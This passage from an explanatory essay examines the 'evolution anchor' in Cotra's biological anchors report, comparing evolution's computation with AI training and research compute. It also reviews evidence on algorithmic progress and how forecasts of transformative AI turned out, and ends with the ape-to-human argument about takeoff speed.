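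Models trained at this scale can do a lot. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They also describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and takes about 40 minutes per task. MirrorCode, another test, gives models weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long. The best score as of July was 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

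Current AI systems still can't do everything people can. In November, Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. The computation used so far has therefore produced systems that are very good at many things and inadequate at others. A machine that can do everything a person can may require more.

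### One lifetime of computation

The lifetime anchor comes from a very short calculation. Cotra supposes that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

This includes sleep, and starting at conception would make no real difference. The brain's speed affects the total much more. Carlsmith's plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives lifetimes of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, so even at the top of that range, training Grok 4 took more computation than growing up does.

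*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that a chip with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s costs $1.50 to $3 an hour to rent and runs at 15% to 35% of that speed during the main stage of training. At those rates, this much computation, 10^24 FLOP, costs between $1 million and $6 million. If AI methods used computation as efficiently as a child's brain does, thousands of companies could afford to train the equivalent of an educated adult.

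Cotra doubted in 2020 that machines would learn this efficiently. The report's version of the hypothesis multiplies the anchor by a thousand, a factor Cotra chose "somewhat arbitrarily", to get a median requirement of 10^27 FLOP. One reason for the increase is that larger models also need more training data. A model that takes ten times as much computation to run usually has about ten times as many parameters to set, so training it takes about a hundred times as much computation. Another reason is that evolution may have given babies innate abilities, such as an intuitive grasp of faces, solid objects or the structure of language. Developers would have to find out by trial and error how to build these in, or use extra computation to let the model learn them.

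Even with the factor of a thousand, the hypothesis implied that $30 million to $1 billion would probably have been enough to train transformative AI in 2020. Several companies could have afforded that and hadn't done it, which Cotra considered a major point against the lifetime anchor. Training runs have since reached half of the 10^27 FLOP median, using better methods than those of 2020. The literal anchor has failed as a description of current methods, because hundreds of lifetimes' worth of computation have not produced a model that can do everything a person can. The adjusted version looks better than it did in 2020, because models trained with a little less than 10^27 FLOP do a good deal of skilled work, which would be rather surprising if human-level ability required anything like 10^41.

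### Counting the whole search

Comparing Grok 4's training run with the evolution anchor overstates how much more computation evolution used. The anchor's 10^41 FLOP includes the computation of every worm that left no descendants, while Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP includes only the run that worked. It leaves out the computation a company uses before a final training run to do smaller experiments, generate artificial training data and train models that it never releases.

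Denain and Wu estimate that only 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024 went on the final training runs of released models. The pattern is similar at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, but probably more to develop.

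If xAI's spending resembled OpenAI's, including experiments would raise Grok 4's compute from 5×10^26 FLOP to about 5×10^27. This is probably too high, because the percentages are shares of spending and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. But it may also be too low, because every model builds on earlier ones and on other companies' discoveries.

A safer approach is to count all the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which is the successor to xAI. Together they had the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. If all of these chips ran at full speed for a year, they would perform

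6.1×10^6 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 3×10^7 seconds ≈ 2×10^29 FLOP

The true figure for research must be much lower, since chips don't run at full speed and OpenAI used about half of its capacity in 2025 to serve customers. Earlier years add little because capacity was growing so fast; OpenAI's grew about seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025. Even if the five companies had three times as much capacity throughout 2026, their total to date would be below 10^30 FLOP. That total leaves out universities and other companies, but they would need to have used ten times as much as these five to raise it by an order of magnitude.

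The people who did the research also did some computing, in their heads. Suppose that 100,000 researchers worked on AI for ten years, and count every second of those years, including the ones they spent asleep:

10^5 people × 3×10^8 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s = 3×10^28 FLOP

At the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain, this would be 3×10^30. By either estimate, engineers' brains and chips together have used at least ten orders of magnitude less computation than evolution did.

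Later developers also don't have to repeat the whole search. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier needs fewer experiments of its own because it can learn from publications, rumours or the behaviour of its rivals' models. MiniMax had the highest share of spending on final runs, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai doesn't fit the pattern, and three companies are too few to establish one. The point still matters for the comparison with evolution, because AI developers as a group also started from what others had already found.

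### Charging for the human record

Language models learn from things people wrote. A model that predicts the next line of a proof or a medical textbook benefits from centuries of work that its developer did not fund. AlphaStar also learned from people. According to *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), an essay by a sceptic of near-term AI, StarCraft II was too complex for AlphaStar to learn from scratch, so it first imitated a large collection of games between people. Developers also pay experts to produce training material. Forethought, a research organisation, cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for AI to learn from.

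A critic can therefore say that AI looks cheap only because evolution and human culture had already paid for most of it. Culture's share has an upper limit that is easy to calculate. About 10^11 people have ever been born. Many of them died as children, so an average of 10^24 FLOP each, which is 32 years of thinking, should be generous. Even if we charge AI developers for every thought that anyone has ever had, the bill is

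10^11 people × 10^24 FLOP = 10^35 FLOP

This vastly overestimates what went into the training data, because most people left no writing and hardly any of their thinking was about things a language model can use. Even so, the estimate is a million times smaller than the evolution anchor.

| What is counted | FLOP | Orders of magnitude below 10^41 |
|---|---|---|
| One human life to age 32 | 10^24 | 17 |
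| Grok 4's training run | 5×10^26 | 14.3 |
| The same run with experiments, at OpenAI's ratio | 5×10^27 | 13.3 |
| 100,000 researchers thinking for ten years | 3×10^28 | 12.5 |
| All chips of five leading developers for a year, at full speed | 2×10^29 | 11.7 |
| Every human life ever lived | 10^35 | 6 |

The calculation shows that the work of human culture can't account for the gap between evolution's computation and the engineers'. It doesn't address the deeper objection that the people who wrote the text had evolved brains. If we include the computation evolution used to produce those brains, the total for engineered AI is 10^41 FLOP plus a negligible amount, and it would have been about the same however efficient or wasteful the engineers had been.

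Whether to include evolution's 10^41 FLOP depends on the purpose of the comparison. A forecaster wants to know how much more computation developers will need, starting from what they have today. They already have the text, and using it doesn't require evolving its authors again, so the forecast should leave out the 10^41. The objection does hold against the argument that engineers are 100 billion times better at searching than evolution because they have used 10^30 FLOP where it used 10^41. Engineers had an enormous number of examples of intelligence, which evolution lacked.

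In some areas, engineers have trained AI without human examples. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. But board games have simple rules and clear outcomes, so a computer can generate and score as many games as training requires. We can therefore infer little from AlphaZero about how much computation developers would need to produce general intelligence without human data.

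Human data also helps less as models improve. Forethought describes a rough "human-quality ceiling", the best data that developers can easily get from experts or their existing work. Filtering web pages and hiring bankers both bring training data closer to this ceiling. To go beyond it, developers or their AI systems must create data better than any human example. Forethought thinks this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. But it expects this to be harder than collecting what already exists. If so, the low cost of AI so far may be a poor guide to the cost of going well beyond human ability.

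### The gap in sample efficiency

The text shows what people know and, less completely, how they reason. It doesn't contain the mechanism that lets people learn so much from little data, and current models have nothing comparable.

Cotra calculates that a person would need about 100 billion seconds to read GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens, or 100 lifetimes of reading day and night. At Grimmer's figure of 20,000 words heard or used a day, a 32-year-old has encountered about 230 million words, or roughly 300 million tokens, so GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of a thousand lifetimes. The gap has since grown. Forethought says that today's language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes. If a person processes 300 million tokens, that would be 30 trillion to 300 trillion.

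The gap in computation is much smaller than the gap in data, because a brain does far more computation per word. If Grok 4 learned from 30 trillion tokens, its training used about 2×10^13 FLOP per token. A person whose brain performs 10^24 FLOP while taking in 300 million tokens uses about 3×10^15 per token, or 200 times as much. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since most of the brain's computation goes to seeing, moving and other things besides language. Still, some of the difference in sample efficiency may come from how developers have chosen to spend their money. While text was plentiful and chips were expensive, they had little reason to use more computation on each token.

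People also learn from much more than words. The eyes send the brain about ten million bits per second, which adds up to nearly 10^15 bytes over 32 years of waking life. Thirty trillion tokens of text are about 10^14 bytes, so by this measure a person has received more data than a language model. But people who are blind from birth learn to speak, reason and do mathematics well, so the volume of visual data can't explain why human learning is efficient.

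The difference is easier to see in a game, where the person and the machine practise the same thing. According to the sceptic's essay, AlphaStar played the equivalent of 60,000 years of StarCraft II after it had finished imitating people. The essay allows a professional player 23 years of practice, or 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, and concludes that people learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast. Cotra puts AlphaStar's experience at 10,000 lifetimes, about five times the essay's figure. The essay also reports that some top players think AlphaStar's results levelled off because it had so few opponents at its level that they met it repeatedly and worked out how to beat it, while AlphaStar had stopped learning.

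The essay argues from this that general intelligence *is* the ability to learn quickly, and that larger training runs can't make up for lacking it. It adds that many occupations will never have thousands of times more data than a person needs. In psychotherapy, for example, hardly any sessions are recorded because of privacy concerns. This is a serious problem for methods that need so much data, but less serious than the factor of 2,500 suggests, because developers can copy a trained model. The essay also makes the stronger claim that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. That no longer holds, because AI systems produced new mathematical results in 2026, so systems that learn slowly can evidently still achieve a lot with enough data.

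But the gap hasn't closed. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models get better at a complicated board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, by playing it repeatedly. As of July 2026, there was little evidence that they did. Models can learn from text in their context without any change to their parameters, and Forethought considers this in-context learning much more sample-efficient than training. But it is less flexible than human learning and doesn't work over similarly long periods. Forethought finds it unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved, if at all.

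### Evolution, childhood or neither

Whether this gap reflects badly on AI depends on what a training run corresponds to. If pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, is like a childhood, then models learn very inefficiently, but if it is like evolution, needing only 30 trillion tokens when starting from random numbers is remarkably efficient. Three well-known researchers gave different answers in interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the autumn of 2025.

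Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks it is like neither. Animals learn by trying things and seeing what happens, and nobody shows a squirrel the correct next action. A language model in pretraining only learns what a person would say next. It has no goal in the world and gets no feedback from the world when it is wrong. Sutton also said that understanding a squirrel would get us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. If that's right, evolution did most of the difficult work of producing intelligence long before there were people, and the written record contains only the last and perhaps easiest part.

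Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied that animals learn less from experience than Sutton implies. A newborn zebra runs within hours, which it can't have learned by trial and error, so most of its ability must come from evolution. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they get a usable starting point by training models to imitate internet text. Karpathy calls this pretraining "crappy evolution." In his view, it fills the model with knowledge and also builds the internal machinery that allows in-context learning. Only building the machinery resembles what evolution did, and Karpathy suspects that models would be better off with less of the knowledge.

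Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, thinks training a model somewhat resembles both childhood and evolution, but that neither comparison fits well. A fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows far less, but understands what they know more deeply. Evolution could explain why people are so good at seeing and moving, since our ancestors did both for hundreds of millions of years. Algebra and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone specifically for them, yet people still learn them from few examples. Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning than models do, in addition to whatever specific knowledge they are born with.

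Forethought similarly observes that the brain's learning algorithm evolved for life on the savanna but also works for string theory. This seems to me the most informative fact in the dispute. Inborn knowledge of faces and falling objects would help little with string theory, so evolution must have produced something more general, which the models lack.

What counts as the engineers' search also depends on what training is compared to. If training corresponds to childhood learning, Grok 4 used about 500 times as much computation as a person does in childhood, and the counterpart of evolution is the researchers' work designing the model and its training method, which took no more than about 10^30 FLOP. If training corresponds to evolution, the counterpart of childhood is what the model learns afterwards in use, which so far isn't much.

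Under both readings, the engineers' search has used far less computation than evolution's, but it hasn't yet found a learner that can master almost any job from a few years of experience, as evolution did. Until someone builds a machine that learns as quickly as a person, we can't infer from the difference in computation how much more efficiently engineers search.

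## How the evolutionary figure enters forecasts of arrival dates

If engineers search at least as well as natural selection does, 10^41 FLOP is a rough ceiling on the computation needed to train transformative AI. A forecaster can use this ceiling without knowing how much better engineers search, and can turn it into a date by estimating when a developer could afford that much computation. Cotra did this in 2020 for six possible requirements, the largest of which was the evolutionary figure.

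### Six hypotheses about the requirement

Cotra starts with a probability distribution over the computation needed to train a transformative model using 2020 methods. For each later year, Cotra estimates the most computation anyone could afford for a single training run. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by that year is the share of the distribution below that amount.

Three of the hypotheses are the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors. The other three, to which Cotra gave the most thought, assume a neural network somewhat larger than the brain. It uses 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience and has about 3×10^14 parameters, in line with the usual ratio of parameters to computation in existing networks. The training requirement is then

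FLOP per second of experience × horizon length × number of data points

The horizon length is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It might be about a second for writing grammatical English and years for an ability like learning a profession. Cotra called it the biggest source of uncertainty and split the range into three parts: up to 17 minutes, from there to about 12 days, and from there to 32 years. The median for the middle part is about nine hours, or 3×10^4 seconds. The median requirement of 3×10^34 FLOP therefore implies about 10^14 data points:

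10^16 × 3×10^4 × 10^14 = 3×10^34 FLOP

| Hypothesis | Weight | Median requirement, 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | 10^28 FLOP |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 10^31 FLOP |
| Genome anchor | 10% | 3×10^33 FLOP |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3×10^34 FLOP |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 10^38 FLOP |
| Evolution anchor | 10% | 10^41 FLOP |
| More than any of these | 10% | none given |

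The lifetime median is 10^28 FLOP, ten times the 10^27 FLOP mentioned earlier. Because no company had yet trained a transformative model, Cotra ruled out training requirements below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and assigned less probability to those between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP.

Another reason Cotra left the evolution anchor's median at 10^41 is that lowering it by several orders of magnitude would have put it below the long-horizon network's median. That would have been odd, because the evolution hypothesis is supposed to describe a world in which training works less well than gradient descent usually does.

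### A soft upper bound

Ahuja and Schmidt call this ceiling a "soft upper bound" because it holds only if the methods people design are at least as efficient as natural selection. Cotra estimates only about a 10% chance that developers would need more computation than evolution used, and thinks 25% would be defensible but can't see how anyone would defend 50%.

Cotra's main evidence is that AI had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with far less computation than it took to evolve those abilities. By Cotra's count, AlphaStar's training run used less computation than animals' nervous systems together performed in one second. If engineers were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar would have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish.

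That is good evidence about playing StarCraft but weaker evidence about finding a learner as general as a person. The bound could also fail if intelligence evolved on Earth by luck. Cotra assumes that developers have whatever data and environments the training requires, so the bound leaves out the computation needed to simulate a world. Anyone who takes these problems seriously has a reason to prefer Cotra's 25% to 10%.

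In the calculation of dates, Cotra assumes that if developers need more than the evolution anchor, transformative AI does not arrive this century.

### What developers could afford

Three trends determine the largest affordable training run. According to Epoch AI's explainer, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the computation needed, up to a limit that differed between hypotheses.

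Multiplied together, these rates make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year after 2025. On these assumptions, 10^41 FLOP stays out of reach for about half a century. AlphaStar cost around $1 million to train, so a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. By 2070, prices would have fallen a millionfold and algorithms would have improved a millionfold, if they hadn't reached their limit. If the American economy grew by 2.5% a year from $21 trillion in 2020, 1% of it would by then be about $700 billion:

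10^17 × 10^6 × 10^6 × 7×10^11 = 7×10^40 FLOP

Cotra's full distribution gives about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. *Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten's review of the report, puts the 50% mark at 2052. Cotra rounded this to 2050 and warned in the post *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were "very much in flux".

### Eighteen orders of magnitude

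The date depends heavily on the growth rate. A retrospective from 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares two rates: effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, which it gives as the forecasters' expectation, and 10.7-fold, which is closer to what happened. (The lower figure is rough. The essay also uses 3.6 for the actual growth in physical computation, and Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply less.)

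The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP, so the evolution anchor was 18 orders of magnitude away. The time to get there is

18 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 32 years, or 18 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 17 years

The faster rate reaches the anchor in about 2037 and the slower one in 2052. Cotra's median is also 2052, but this is a coincidence, since the median depends mostly on much smaller requirements.

At the faster rate, a tenfold error in the biological estimate moves the arrival date by only about a year. Correcting for luck by six orders of magnitude would add 11 years at the slower rate and 6 at the faster one. Replacing Cotra's figure with Ahuja and Schmidt's lower ceiling of 2×10^40 FLOP would bring the date forward by about 15 months at the slower rate and 8 months at the faster one.

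But neither rate is likely to last long enough. The 10.7-fold rate combines 3.6-fold growth in physical computation with a threefold improvement in algorithms. After 17.5 years, the growth in physical computation alone would require a training run of about 5×10^32 FLOP. At the rental prices given earlier for current chips, that run would cost at least $500 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. If prices halved every 2.5 years until 2037, the run would still cost more than $20 trillion.

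Spending growth would become hard to sustain well before then. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or almost $40 billion a year, and that its spending is growing fourfold annually. Three more years at that rate would bring its spending to about $2.5 trillion a year, and a fourth would bring it to $10 trillion. Even at 3.6-fold a year in total, developers would have to sustain the growth for three decades, and chip prices, budgets and algorithms might each reach a limit in that time.

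### How the forecast turned out

In 2025, John Crox compared these assumptions with data from Epoch AI. He was scoring Tom Davidson's later model, but most of the criticisms apply to Cotra too. According to Astral Codex Ten, both forecasters were fairly close on spending and the price of computation. They left out the growing length of training runs, but their biggest error was about algorithms, which they assumed would improve by about 30% a year. In Epoch AI's data, the figure was about 200%, or a threefold improvement each year.

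Cotra spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. The main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that by 2019 an image classifier could match AlexNet, the best of 2012, with 44 times less computation. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers can improve quickly on a narrow task with a clear score but can't practise on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet.

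This adjustment explains less than a third of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. Most of the error came from the study. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an old and easy task, and Astral Codex Ten argues that methods improve faster on harder tasks, where researchers haven't yet found the obvious improvements.

With the new data, Crox's version of Davidson's model predicts AI that can do essentially all economic work in around 2030 instead of around 2040. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to correcting the growth rates, but the faster growth alone moved the date only to late 2034. Crox also cut the requirement from 10^36 to 2×10^32 FLOP, which mattered about as much. The reason given for the cut was that the AI systems of 2024 could already do perhaps 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. That percentage is a rough guess, so the success of the corrected forecast is less clear than the retrospective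 implies.

### What "algorithmic progress" measures

The threefold figure comes from language models trained between 2012 and 2023, and newer estimates range much more widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest. For each of several ability levels, MIRI found the models that had reached it with less training computation than any before and fitted a line through them. A weighted average of the lines gives a sixtyfold improvement per year, and the median gives sixteenfold. Overall, MIRI expected a twentyfold improvement in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

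Other methods give lower figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on one scale, estimates about sixfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the cost of running a model. The price of achieving a given level of test performance has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, the study attributes only a factor of 3 to algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6.

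*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that three well-known estimates nearly agree that computation needs halve every six to eight months. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because one estimate is about training, another is about the cost of running finished models, and the third is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive.

The data are also thin enough to produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training computation. Epoch AI notes that this implies a yearly improvement by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. The more elaborate statistical estimates usually assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, and one critic calculated that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

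A forecast based on 10^41 FLOP depends on whether the gains help developers go beyond what anyone has achieved or only help them catch up. Much of what MIRI measures is catching up. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a model called BERT with 3% of the training computation. But someone had to train BERT first, so distillation doesn't show that the best model could have been much better for the same computation. Catch-up rates therefore probably overstate how fast developers are approaching the evolution anchor.

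Better data may account for a large part of the rest. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, so a tenfold gain in efficiency each year would amount to about a millionfold gain between them. Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that the differences between their algorithms could explain a gain that large. Over the same period, developers moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully selected text and artificial examples aimed at particular skills. Such data can raise scores quickly where developers can make good examples, but it may not reduce the compute needed for a general ability that no one knows how to write examples for.

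The other explanation is that some improvements only help at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured in orders of magnitude, to two such changes: the move to Transformers and a correction to the balance between model size and training data, which had increasingly favoured models too large for their data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how this could mislead anyone measuring progress. If a new algorithm's lead over an old one grows with the computation used, and computation grows every year, one invention looks like a steady stream of them when progress is measured against the old algorithm. Measuring against the new algorithm may show no progress over the same years.

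*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that if the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, forecasters can't simply multiply them by physical computation, as the formula for effective compute does. In the extreme case the paper considers, better algorithms help only developers with enough computation to use them.

Growth in computation and improvement in algorithms would then not be independent, and the 10.7-fold rate would be even harder to sustain, because much of the measured progress in algorithms would stop once budgets stopped growing. The requirement itself would also become less definite. "10^41 FLOP with 2020 methods" refers to how those methods would perform with 18 orders of magnitude more computation than any run of the time used, and no single factor would convert that figure into an equivalent for 2026 methods.

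The evidence for scale dependence still relies on extrapolation from small models. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

### Objections to the method

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) rejects the whole approach. It opens with an imaginary conversation in which Moravec predicts strong AI for about 2010. Its central claim is that the resources biology used don't constrain a machine that works differently. Yudkowsky expects progress to come from new paradigms. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he compares Cotra's extrapolation to claiming that Eliza, a simple 1960s chatbot, would have matched GPT-3 given enough computing power. Even if 2020 methods would work at some enormous scale, researchers would probably first find a method that needs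 less computing power, so an upper bound is a poor guide to the actual date.

Carl Shulman replied that better software has mostly followed better hardware, because researchers find good algorithms fairly soon after they have enough computation to test them. On this view, new paradigms matter, but when they arrive depends on computation. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky objects that Yudkowsky mostly attacks assumptions the report explicitly doesn't make. Cotra claims only that researchers could probably train a transformative model within a few years, given 2020 methods and an amount of computation between that of a human lifetime and that of evolution. This gives limits on the date more than a best guess, as the title of another Karnofsky essay suggests: *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

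Treating the method as only setting limits answers the charge that Cotra expected engineers to copy biology, but it also makes the objection to her dates partly right. Its median would not be the year to expect transformative AI, though many people used it that way. Astral Codex Ten concludes that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than 2050, but the reason so far has been faster progress within deep learning, not a new paradigm.

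Jennifer Lin argued that the model could be too optimistic because evolution searched over kinds of brain that the methods of 2020 couldn't represent. Brains have feedback connections throughout, change their structure during life, and update their state in more complicated ways than artificial networks do. If general intelligence depends on such features, using 10^41 FLOP on 2020 architectures might not produce it, and Lin could imagine the breakthroughs needed taking well over 30 years. The success of Transformers since then counts against the strong form of this objection, but their slow learning and inability to keep learning from experience are what one would expect if Lin was partly right.

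The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model mostly restates an assumption that Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computation, will continue. If chips keep getting cheaper for enough decades, any computing requirement becomes affordable. Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast has background assumptions and that this one wasn't tested, because AI seems likely to arrive before the trend breaks.

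The size of the problem depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose that prices had stayed at their 2020 level and a developer could spend $200 billion, enough for 10^28.3 FLOP. At Cotra's assumed rate of algorithmic progress, reaching the medium-horizon requirement would take about 50 years, and reaching the evolution anchor would take more than a century. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the first would take 13 years and the second 27. Nostalgebraist had also briefly mentioned that the estimate of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and this turned out to be the more important criticism.

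### How much the evolution anchor mattered

Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the medium-horizon hypothesis and dropping all the others barely changes Cotra's forecast, because the high and low ones roughly cancel out. Cotra's published results give a similar answer for the evolution anchor alone. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, proposed cutting its weight from 10% to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient. If the anchor contributes nothing before 2050 and the other weights rise in proportion, the chance of transformative AI by 2050 goes up from 47% to

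47% × 0.97 / 0.90 ≈ 51%

This moves the median forward by two or three years. Dropping the anchor completely gives 52%. Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress has a much larger effect.

The evolution anchor does noticeably affect the probability of late dates. Cotra's forecast gives a 22% probability to dates after 2100, including never. Ten points of this come from the possibility that developers need more computation than evolution used. The six hypotheses supply the other 12, of which up to 10 could come from the evolution anchor.

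Treating evolution as an upper limit on the computation needed could affect the forecast more than the weight given to the evolution anchor. If the chance of needing more computation than evolution used rose from 10% to 25%, and the other probabilities shrank in proportion, the probability of arrival by 2050 would fall to 39%. At 50%, it would fall to 26%, and the median arrival date would be after 2100. But Cotra had reasons from machine learning to think there was about an 80% chance that the long-horizon requirement or a smaller one would be enough, so the appeal to evolution added only ten points to the 90% chance that evolution's computation would be enough.

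The evolutionary argument would have added far more to a sceptic's confidence. Cotra could understand someone giving only a one-in-three chance that the long-horizon requirement, or a smaller one, would be enough. If that person gave evolution's computation a 90% chance of being enough, more than half of their total confidence would come from the evolutionary argument. In 2020 the argument was therefore most useful to people who doubted that neural networks would get much further at an affordable size, and they have less reason to doubt that now. Ahuja and Schmidt already thought in 2023 that the biological anchors had become less informative, because forecasters could extrapolate from what existing AI systems could do. Crox's requirement of 2×10^32 FLOP came from an estimate of that kind.

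## What the step from apes to humans says about takeoff speed

An estimate of all the computation in evolutionary history can help predict when advanced AI will arrive. It can't show how fast AI will improve once it reaches human level, but the timing of events within that history might. Animals had nervous systems for nearly 600 million years before the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, and humans appeared only about 6 million years later. People who expect a fast takeoff often cite this contrast.

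### The argument and its arithmetic

The argument has five premises:

1. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to the minds of apes.
2. It took only about 6 million more years to get from apes to humans.
3. Humans are vastly more capable than other apes.
4. The steps that were quick for evolution will also be quick for engineers, compared with the steps before them.
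5. Minds do not become much harder to improve just above the human level.

If all five are true, AI should go from ape level to well past human level in a small fraction of the time it took to reach ape level.

The first two premises are uncontroversial. The third depends on how one measures capability, and much of the debate is about the fourth. The fifth matters because takeoff starts at the human level, where the evolutionary record stops. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, defends it by arguing that nobody knows of a reason for the difficulty to rise sharply at that point. Human minds also have obvious weaknesses, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. But Yudkowsky notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, which suggests that selection was no longer pushing brain size up. Difficult births may be part of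 the reason, but they would not limit a computer.

To estimate how much computation the last step took, we need the number of our ancestors alive at a typical moment, which is very uncertain. Suppose it was between 100,000 and a million, each with a brain as powerful as a modern human's. Six million years is about 2×10^14 seconds, so the total is

10^5 to 10^6 individuals × 10^15 FLOP/s × 2×10^14 seconds = 2×10^34 to 2×10^35 FLOP

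This is roughly a millionth of the evolution anchor. (The earlier figure of 2×10^36 FLOP assumed ten million individuals, to be on the safe side.)

But the comparison is unfair, because the evolution anchor includes the world's worms and the new figure includes only our ancestors. The last 6 million years account for about 1% of the total if we count the worms in both periods, but the share could be almost anything if we count only our ancestors in both. Suppose our ancestors' brains over the earlier 600 million years were a thousandth as powerful as ours, which is about right for a small mammal. The last step then took about 1% as much computation as everything before it if the earlier ancestors were a thousand times as numerous as the later ones, and ten times as much if they were equally numerous.

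We can also ask what each figure would mean for developers whose effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the faster of the two rates used earlier. The last row of the table uses only the sizes of the finished brains and leaves out the evolution that produced them. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and a network four times as large usually needs about sixteen times as much computation to train.

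| Way of measuring the last step | Extra effective compute | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Our ancestors, as a share of all animals | one part in a million | 13 seconds |
| All animals in both periods | 1% | a day and a half |
| A network four times as large | 16-fold | 14 months |

The calculated time for AI to get from ape level to human level ranges from 13 seconds, which nobody expects, to more than a year. The arithmetic therefore can't determine the speed of takeoff without a further argument about which quantity matters to engineers.

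### Hard for evolution, easy for engineers

Much of the evolution during those hundreds of millions of years was of muscles, digestion and immune systems, which AI developers can ignore. If most of the early work went into such things, the step from apes to humans may be a large part of the developers' work even though it was a small part of evolution's.

Yudkowsky considers a version of this objection in which engineers take eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*, an early human species, and ninety more to reach *Homo sapiens*. This could happen even if engineers are better than evolution at every stage, because their advantage might be huge in the early stages and small at the end. Yudkowsky would still be astonished if it did. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structures, so anyone who could build the shared part should be able to add the rest. The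 scenario also depends on a specific irregularity that nothing in the evidence suggests.

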